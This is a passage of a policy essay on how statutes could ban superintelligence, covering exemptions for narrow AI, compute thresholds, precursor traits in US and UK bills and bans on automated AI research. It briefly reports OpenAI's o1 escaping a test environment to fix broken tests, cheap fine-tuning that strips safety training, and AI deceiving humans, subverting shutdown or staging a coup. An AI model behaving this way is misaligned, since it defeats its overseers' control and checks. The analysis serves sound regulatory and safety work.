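AlphaFold is the clearest case. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program predicts the protein's shape. It cannot browse the web, run a business or decide to study a different protein. Training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 needed, according to the "Engineering the future" chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*. AlphaFold would also qualify under any list of uses that included medical research, and none of the bills' definitions of superintelligence covers it. But a list of exempt designs can become outdated. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024,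 replaced part of the earlier design and added DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, so a clause that described the 2020 version too exactly would have excluded it.

The remaining method is to exempt nothing by name and permit whatever the ban does not cover, as the UK bill does. New products then need nobody's permission, and Parliament has no list to update. But the definition of what is banned is then the only protection for narrow AI. A developer whose hacking program met clause 3 could not claim an exemption, however narrow the program was.

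These methods work better together. Default permission should be the general rule, because nobody can list every harmless program. A short list of exempt designs would add certainty for the makers of systems like AlphaFold, who could show an inspector their training records instead of arguing about what superintelligence means. Uses are better handled as licence conditions. The exemption should apply only to the ban on superintelligence. Aguirre warns that a tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is. A program that designs pathogens needs biosecurity rules whether or not it is narrow.

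### Tool AI from Karnofsky to Aguirre

A list of designs needs a definition of a tool. The idea of tool AI became widely known through Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

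Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given data *D*. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out *A*. If programmers can separate the steps, they can remove the execution step without losing the intelligence. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software allowed this, and he expected the same of AGI.

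He also considered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and tell people what else to collect. Over time, they could let it collect more by itself as they saw that each step worked. That is a reasonable way to run a project, but it is awkward for a statute because the tool becomes slightly more of an agent with each step, and there is no obvious point at which it should lose its exemption.

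*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. A person still has to approve the plan, but a company trying to beat a competitor might do so.

Aguirre's version, published 13 years after Karnofsky's, depends less on a program's internal steps. He would allow even quite general and powerful systems if they were under meaningful human control. People must be closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, along with a reason to believe the number.

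A test of human control suits neural networks better than a search for a separate instruction to execute a plan. Programmers write a route planner's steps, but nobody writes the steps that a neural network learns, so an inspector may not find such an instruction. Human control is easier to observe, but it depends on how people use the system. The same product might be a tool in one office and an agent in another where the staff approve everything without reading it.

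### Why users and developers prefer agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs. Users want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive without driving, and an investor would rather have the profit than a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds. Human oversight also slows machines down. If it accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, a faster program can at most double the speed. In chess, people who teamed up with computers at first chose most of the moves themselves. They later picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 their own mistakes were increasingly deciding the games.

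Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by limiting itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

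The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because their users want it, so any company with an exempt tool will have a commercial reason to add a little more autonomy. That is a reason to police the exemption, but not to abandon it. Karnofsky had already answered the argument that people would build agents to outrace their rivals, saying that the appropriate remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe ones. A ban would be one way to do that. Branwen accepts that legal regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

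The argument about intelligence is less of a problem for a drafter. Many of the choices Branwen describes take place inside the computer, such as which part of a picture to examine or which example to learn from. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its actions were limited to moves on a Go board. A law can permit choices like these and still forbid a system from sending messages, spending money or running programs on other machines.

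The same kind of training is more worrying if it gives a general model habits that its developer did not want. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of a test environment to fix broken tests. An exemption should therefore depend on how the finished system behaves, as well as on what the developer meant to build.

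### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is much harder to classify than AlphaFold. It would be general and perhaps far more capable than people, but would have no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) described the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it.

The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. An inference machine would then use all the theories to answer questions. In simplified form, if *D* is the data and *T* is a theory, the probability that *y* is the right answer to question *x* is:

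P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*), added up over all the theories.

If two theories fit the data equally well but only one implies that a drug works, the system should report that the answer is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system to give accurate probabilities, regardless of what people do after hearing them.

They suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that would check each action an agent proposed and block it if the probability of serious harm was too high. They also hope it could help researchers work out how to build superintelligent agents safely. Sobel's bill might make that last project a crime in Britain, since intended benefits would not be a defence.

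A list of uses would hardly settle the status of the Scientist AI, which could answer any scientific question. Under a list of designs, it would meet the condition about goals but fail the one about training for a single field, so its status would depend on whether the statute required both. If the law permitted everything outside its definition of superintelligence, the Scientist AI's status would depend on that definition. The US summary's definition, which compares AI with humans, would ban a sufficiently capable Scientist AI even if it never acted. S.2938 also requires autonomy, but its "easily modified" clause would count against a Scientist AI that a simple wrapper could turn into an agent.

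Accurate answers would not prevent this. A Scientist AI's lack of goals protects the public only while its operator controls who can ask it questions and what software they can connect to it. A version that anybody can download should not get a licence, but one with secure weights and a record of every question reasonably could, like other systems that are strong in generality and intelligence but weak in autonomy.

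It is also uncertain whether the training would produce a system without goals. Branwen thought the risk of a tool starting to behave like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, imitated agents well. Bengio hopes to avoid this problem with a system that would try to explain why people write what they write instead of imitating them. An inspector should still test for goal-directed behaviour before accepting that such a system has no goals.

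### General models that design proteins

AlphaFold is easy to exempt partly because, for years, only specialist systems did that kind of work well. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five target molecules.

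An internal research model matched or outperformed specialist models on many design tasks, according to the announcement excerpted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). Specialist models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory work.

Other companies' general models are also improving at protein work. *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* (Губайловский) describes a test that Xinming Tu, of the company Phylo, ran in early November. Tu asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins. The newest versions of Claude beat specialist networks trained on huge collections of protein sequences.

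A list of exempt uses would treat AlphaFold and GPT-6 alike whenever both worked on proteins. Listing exempt designs is better because it would exempt AlphaFold but leave GPT-6, which can do much besides biology, to the general definition.

However, the losses from exempting only narrow systems may grow. Aguirre argued that people might lose "surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI, partly because some of the most capable AI systems were narrow. If general models become the best tools in one field after another, scientists will lose more from a law that permits only narrow ones. The protein results do not show that this has happened across science. A ban with a threshold well above GPT-6 would also leave present models legal without any exemption.

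### A general model restricted to one use

A company might restrict a general model to one field to qualify for an exemption. If it does this by instructing GPT-6 to discuss only proteins, its customers get a narrow service, but the company still has a general model. The law could exempt the customers and still apply the rules for general AI to the company.

The words "easily modified" lead to the same result, because many restrictions cost almost nothing to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

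AlphaFold is at the other extreme. If making it as general as GPT-4 took as much computation as training GPT-4, the change would need about 100,000 times the computation used to train AlphaFold. That is about ten million times the limit under a rule that counts a modification as easy only if it takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

| Restriction | How someone could remove it | Is the model narrow? |
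|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Ignore them | No |
| Instructions or a filter on questions | Edit or bypass the software | No |
| Training to refuse other work | Train it a little more | No |
| Leaving other fields out of the training data | Supply the missing knowledge | Possibly |
| Training a small model on one field only | Train what is largely a new model | Yes |

Leaving material out of the training data can make a restriction last longer. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that might help someone make biological weapons. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question. Removing a model's knowledge of other fields therefore does not necessarily remove its general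 ability to reason about them.

Some specialist models began as general ones. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, a protein-engineering model, by further training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mainly on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that, during GPT-4b micro's development, larger models trained on more data did predictably better on protein benchmarks. Such a specialist model may keep some of the original's general ability. The exemption's requirements should therefore depend on whether the parent model was legal. If it was, restoring the lost abilities would usually only recreate a legal model. If the parent was illegal, the developer should have to prove that the prohibited abilities are gone.

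The best proof that a model's broader abilities are gone would be a serious but failed attempt to restore them. An independent team could receive the weights, the training records and a budget of 1% of the original training cost, and try to make the model useful in other fields. Ordinary test scores are weaker evidence, because a model that has learned to refuse a task may still be able to do it.

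The kind of numerical guarantee that Aguirre wants would be difficult to give. If *n* independent attempts to get round a restriction all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even then, the claim would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried. The exemption should therefore end if someone discovers an easy way to remove the restriction. The developer should then have a short period to withdraw the model or apply for a licence before any penalty applies.

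## Restrict what leads to superintelligence: computing power and listed traits

General models are the hardest to exempt, because they keep getting stronger and nobody knows how strong one can get before it becomes a superintelligence. Most drafters therefore also restrict the computing power that goes into AI, or particular abilities that AI might acquire, well before a system meets the definition of superintelligence.

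Some arms treaties have no such margin. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids countries to use or transfer these lasers but is not meant to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. They want an agreement on superintelligence to prevent accidents too, because they consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

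Stopping a project is also easier before it produces a dangerous model. Aguirre warns that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that somebody might leak or steal it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is more invasive.

The size of the margin depends on how uncertain the drafter is. Suppose a drafter thinks superintelligence could first appear at any scale of training between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. A limit at the middle of that range, 10^27, has a 50% chance of being too high. At 10^26 the chance falls to 25%, and at 10^25 to zero. The range is invented, but anyone who is very unsure should set the limit far below their best guess for the same reason. Each reduction also bans more harmless models.

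### Counting training FLOP

A language model learns by processing text and adjusting its weights. If it uses *N* weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and learns from *D* tokens, its training takes about 6*ND* operations (FLOP). For each weight and token, about two operations go into processing the text and four into working out the adjustments. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give a rounded figure of 3 × 10^24.

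An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, then adjusting for idle time. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues would require countries to keep any larger cluster in a declared, monitored facility. A developer could still train illegally on a smaller, hidden cluster, but only very slowly.

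The statute has to specify which operations count. Scher and colleagues count the operations in any process that adjusts a model's weights, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft counts the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot reduce the total by switching number formats.

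Their definition seems to leave out the computation used to generate training material, because generating it does not adjust any weights. A developer could have a large existing model write millions of worked examples for a small new model and count only the small model's training. Aguirre would count all the computation that goes into a model's output, which might close this gap. He notes that the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include less computation than his proposal.

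### Thresholds and their consequences

The thresholds in the main proposals range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is already law. Limits in FLOP/s, or operations per second, apply to running a model.

| Threshold | Source | What it covers | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
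| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Later tuning of a trained model | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | New training | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | All training of a general-purpose model | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, report incidents and secure the model |
| 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre | Training and running | Reports to a regulator |
| 10^26 FLOP | S.2938 | Training | Federal testing |
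| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | All computation behind a model's output | Ban |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre | Running | Ban |

The lowest proposed limit on new training is a thousandth of the highest, because the drafters want to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, so he set his cap above every model that existed in March 2025 and left AGI mainly to liability and licensing. The lower limit would affect far more people. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips to train V3 at about $5.6 million, which implies that a run at the lower limit, 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $1.7 million.

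Neither the European threshold nor the one in S.2938 bans anything. A company can try to rebut the European presumption by showing that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

Under the treaty draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would face heavy supervision. The developer's country would have to report the code, data and expected FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

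The separate limit on later tuning deals with models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many, so governments can prevent large improvements to these models but cannot stop people from using them. Smaller changes would remain possible, such as the ten-example fine-tuning that overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, which would fall far below the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

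Aguirre's cap on running covers a whole system of connected networks, so it is the only ban in the table that limits how many copies work together or how fast. But the cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, is very high. Running a language model takes about 2*N* operations per token, or 7.4 × 10^10 for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. An operator could therefore run about 27 million copies of such a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, over ten times as fast as people speak. With a model 100 times larger, the operator could still run 270,000 copies. A few thousand well-coordinated copies might be enough to outwork 20,000 experts, so a drafter worried about collectives would need a much lower cap.

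### Advantages of a computing limit

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. A developer can estimate the FLOP in advance, since it has to choose the size of the model and buy or rent the chips. An official can therefore block a training run before it starts, and a court can decide whether the developer exceeded the limit without assessing how intelligent the model is.

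Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hide. Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of those chips, so governments could monitor most of the supply through a handful of firms.

A number also leaves less room for argument than a word such as "dangerous". Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries could dispute the size of a particular explosion, but not the limit.

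### Why FLOP are a loose guide to ability

Two developers can get very different results from the same amount of computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3, released five months later, with less than a tenth as much, and V3 did better on most of the standard tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. The European presumption would apply to Meta's model but not to DeepSeek's.

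Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets officials lower the limits.

Some of a model's ability comes from how its operator uses it after training. It may solve harder problems with more time to reason, better tools or other copies to work with, none of which changes its training FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a trend toward such gains could weaken their agreement, which mainly restricts training.

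A training limit can also catch harmless systems, such as a model that only drives cars but takes more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would let officials authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, subject to a veto by the United States or China. This makes the limit less rigid, but a project's legality then depends partly on an official's judgment of its purpose.

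Aguirre describes computing power as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and accepts that a cap might allow some dangerous systems. A developer can also plan a training run to finish just below the cap. A drafter who wants to cover dangerous systems that fall below the cap has to regulate what they can do.

### The six traits in S.5493

The Sanders–Casar bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use.

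Reason lists two of the traits: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, a statement from Sanders' office gives this as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw.

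Each trait could also cover software that few people would call a step toward superintelligence.

| Trait | Ordinary software it might cover |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A coding assistant that engineers use at an AI company |
| Hacking into computers | A program that tests a bank's defences with the bank's permission |
| Helping to design weapons | A chemistry model that predicts which compounds are toxic |
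| Deceiving humans | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that rewrites its own tools |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | A monitoring program that restarts itself after someone closes it |

Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professional players in 2019, partly by bluffing. It is as narrow as AlphaFold, but exempting narrow AI from the definition of superintelligence would not protect it from a separate ban on deception. A drafter who wants to exempt narrow AI therefore has to repeat the exemption in the list of traits or define the traits more tightly. For example, the ban on deception could apply only to systems that mislead their own operators about what they are doing.

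Banning a system for any one of six traits increases the chance of banning a harmless product. Suppose a harmless product has a 5% chance of displaying each trait, and the traits are independent. The chance that it displays at least one is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If the law required two traits, the chance of a mistaken ban would fall to about 3%, but a system that was superb at hacking and had none of the other traits would become legal. The traits are not fully independent, because a model that is good at programming tends to have several of them at once, so the chance of displaying at least one would probably be lower than 26%.

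The phrase "could lead to" might broaden the ban further. If a court treated the six traits as examples, a prosecutor could argue that the ability to write software or learn from mistakes was also a precursor. A drafter can prevent this by stating that the list is complete and that only Congress may add to it.

### Models already in use

Reason's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories are developing today. When Sanders and Casar introduced it in September 2026, their press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason accepts that whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

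The facts support Reason's claim about hacking. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A court might read "automate" as automating the whole research process, which would help a company accused under the research trait but not one accused under the hacking trait.

The best reply is that a limit with a safety margin may have to fall below what companies have already built. If today's models are too close to superintelligence, a ban that allowed all of them would fail. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, and they cite arms treaties that also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. START I, signed in 1991, made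 the United States and the Soviet Union phase out thousands of nuclear warheads.

The bill might also let companies remove a model's dangerous capabilities and keep the rest of the model. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the removal of these capabilities, including subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. But attacking software takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing its flaws, so removing one ability may damage the other.

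This reply justifies a low limit, but not making people criminals on the day the law takes effect. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and ban only large new training runs and substantial tuning. S.5493 also bans possession, and Reason notes that its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Unless the bill gives companies time to comply, an executive could be prosecuted over a model that was legal when the company trained it. A better draft would allow a fixed period to remove a listed trait or surrender the weights, and begin criminal liability only afterward. The sponsors should also tell voters plainly that the ban covers some current products.

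### The UK bill's three kinds of precursor

The UK bill handles existing models differently. ControlAI divided precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and the bill treats each category more severely than the one before it. The Secretary of State, a government minister, must specify the examples in the table and may add others.

| Precursor | Required examples | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
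| Resource | Computing power | Suppliers monitor their customers | Civil penalty |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving it | Fine |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Ban | Up to life imprisonment, or a fine of up to 10% of turnover |

The bill sets no FLOP limit, and a company could use any number of chips for lawful work. The minister would designate the most important suppliers of computing power. These suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its machines to commit an offence under the bill. Under these rules, the government would learn where the chips were.

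For skills, the bill restricts only improvement, so a company could keep a model that can already hack. The required precautions include filtering the training data and ensuring that training does not reward the listed skills. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that might carry over, such as programming, since a model that gets better at writing code will usually get better at hacking. The minister would have to publish the reasoning behind the precautions, including why they were no stricter than necessary, and review it at least every six months. Even so, a serious attempt to stop models from improving at hacking might also stop much of the progress in ordinary programming.

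The skills regime is stricter than the table suggests. Anyone who sets out to materially improve a listed skill can also be convicted of facilitating superintelligence and imprisoned for life, so the fine is mainly for developers who neglect the precautions without that aim. Neglect can also lead to the more serious charge, because failing to take the precautions can be enough to prove recklessness if the failure is connected with the risk and the defendant offers no evidence to the contrary.

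The bill's wording needs work. An improvement is material if it meaningfully increases "the AI system's capacity" for the skill. A new model has no skills before training, so on a literal reading almost any training would count unless the bill named a baseline. The list of high-risk technologies includes vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so the bill might cover a system that designs delivery vans without supervision. The clause that sets the fine also mistakenly refers to a subsection about ministers' reviews. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but a criminal statute should not depend on courts to correct it.

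### The AI Threat Prevention Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal for US federal law published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban "the most dangerous ones outright". The institute's summary cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human controls, which overlap with the traits in S.5493.

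The word "used" matters because a laboratory can run a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover that period.

If the ban depends on the test results, the proposal has an advantage over a bare list of traits. An independent tester would tell the company whether its model was prohibited, so the company would not have to guess how a jury might understand "deceive". But a test before use comes after training, when somebody could already steal the model. A drafter could combine the two methods by using a FLOP limit to decide which training runs may begin and tests for listed traits to decide which finished models people may use.

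### Why ControlAI would ban superintelligence but not most precursors

Leahy and Alfour explain most fully why superintelligence and its precursors deserve different treatment. They believe that nobody could control a superintelligence and that it could stage a coup in the country that built it, so a country would gain by banning it even if no other country did. Precursors, however, have many other uses. Armies use computing power and existing AI in war, biologists use AlphaFold, and most software development now involves AI. A country that gave these up alone would become poorer and weaker while its rivals kept using them.

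The international agreement they want on precursors would therefore take effect only after enough countries had joined. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centres for the same reason. AI companies could build abroad, or spend the money on better algorithms and run them in their existing data centres.

The distinction makes sense for computing power, which has far too many lawful uses for a general ban, but it is harder to maintain for abilities. Because no inspector can safely test whether a system could overcome the state, preventing superintelligence depends mostly on the rules on precursors. Rules that only require monitoring would let a laboratory approach superintelligence legally, while rules strict enough to stop it would impose many of the burdens that Leahy and Alfour don't want a country to bear alone.

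ControlAI's own bill reflects this difficulty. It would monitor computing power without limiting it and would leave existing models legal, as Leahy and Alfour recommend. But it would restrict the improvement of listed skills in Britain without waiting for other countries, and ban automated AI research outright. The ban conflicts less with their argument against acting alone than it may seem to, because that argument concerns computing power and the AI systems already in circulation. A country that bans automated AI research can keep both, although its laboratories would improve their models more slowly than foreign competitors that let AI do the research.

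## Ban automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

A ban on automated AI research prohibits using AI to do the work that might produce a superintelligence. The drafter does not have to define how intelligent a superintelligence would be, and nobody has to test whether a finished system could overcome the state. But AI already does a good deal of this research, so the drafter has to decide how much to allow.

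### Good's intelligence explosion

The case for such a ban goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

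Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for this loop, in which each version of an AI is better at making the next. It can start before Good's machine exists, because the AI only needs to be good at AI research.

Whether an explosion would follow depends on how quickly research gets harder, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes *c* times as long as the one before. If *c* is 0.5, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fit into 24 months. If *c* is 0.9, any number fit into ten years. If *c* is 1 or more, progress never speeds up. Better AI lowers *c* by doing research faster, while running out of easy discoveries raises it. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. A legislator might still want to pass the ban beforehand, because a low *c* would leave little time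 to do so once the loop had started.

### From the Beijing red line to "Ban RSI"

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that listed red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

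That wording is stricter than it looks. It covers what a system can do, so a laboratory could violate the ban by building an AI that could improve itself unaided, even if the AI never tried. It also requires human assistance as well as approval, so a manager's signature alone would not be enough.

American legislators took up the idea in 2026. Ro Khanna's planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would back its temporary ban with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). On 6 November, Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, Reason reported. In a podcast interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone, which he thought might win some Republican support. He wanted it to apply until people had better control of the situation. He objected to RSI going "unabated", a word that leaves open whether he would stop RSI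 or only slow it.

When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S.5493, the much longer bill he had introduced with Sanders. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes is the trait concerning AI research, which covers any system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" that research. Because this wording covers what a model can do, however it is used, a model that could automate AI research would be illegal even if a hospital used it only to schedule operations. A short bill that copied the wording would ban a kind of model, so to ban the process of recursive self-improvement, Casar would have to describe what people may not do with the model.

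### Research that people do themselves

Scher and colleagues would go further than Casar by restricting some AI research regardless of who does it. Their draft treaty targets research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on scattered home computers could do both. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted and would enforce them through legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers.

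Restrictions on research topics cover human researchers because better algorithms make a limit on computing power less effective, whoever discovers them. A ban on automation alone would let a laboratory with enough talented people reach superintelligence without automating its research, though probably later. But a restriction on topics can apply to a graduate student working at a whiteboard, and it requires officials to judge which ideas are dangerous before anyone has tested them. A ban on automation alone is weaker, but it is easier to defend in a free society because it doesn't restrict the student's work.

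In November 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent forecasts that AI research would be automated between 2028 and 2033. They expect that AI could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

### Four places for the line

A clause that forbids an AI to alter itself, as the term "self-improvement" suggests, would not fit how laboratories usually improve language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, and the developer trains a new model instead of letting the old one edit itself. The clause would therefore allow a model to write all the code for its successor, but it might prohibit an office agent from saving notes on how to do a task better next time.

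A ban on AI that designs its successors is closer to Good's argument. The ban would have to exempt weaker successors, since developers often use a large model to produce training material for a small, cheap one. The word "designs" is a bigger problem, because a new model results from thousands of choices about data, architecture and training, and an AI might make some of them, suggest others and write the code for nearly all. Neither side in a trial could easily prove who had designed the model.

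The law could instead forbid research in which no human decides what to do next. This fits the Beijing statement and is easier to investigate, because a company can keep a record of who approved what. But a company could also record approvals without real oversight. If agents propose 2,000 experiments a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each one, the laboratory needs about 42 full-time reviewers. If it had only two, they could approve every experiment only by approving most of them without understanding them. The statute should therefore require approval for a few important decisions, not for every experiment.

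The remaining option is to limit the speed of research. The law would apply whenever AI had made research more than, say, twice as fast, regardless of who did the work.

### How much faster automation makes research

If AI takes over 90% of the work in a research project that takes people 100 days, and does it 20 times faster, that part falls from 90 days to 4.5. The other ten days stay the same, so the project takes 14.5 days, about 6.9 times faster than before. If AI takes over only half the work, the project takes 52.5 days, about 1.9 times faster. This is the formula used earlier for fast thinkers.

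| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

The work left to people soon becomes the main constraint on the speed of research. A law that kept people doing a tenth of the work at their old pace would limit the speed-up to tenfold, however good the AI became. If people only had to approve major decisions, and this took 2% of the original time, research could still run almost 50 times faster. Requiring human approval may preserve some control over the direction of research, but it will not keep the pace close to what regulators are used to.

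The share in the formula is a share of working time, which people often confuse with the share of code AI writes. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But if writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time, an AI that wrote all of it 20 times faster would make research only 1.6 times faster. The researcher would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret the results.

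### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public attempt to measure the real figure is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on training compute and staffing.

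METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The most detailed account of the figures outside METR's own report is an unsigned summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The summary says the uncertainty is wide, and that METR would believe a factor near 1.3 or near 3.

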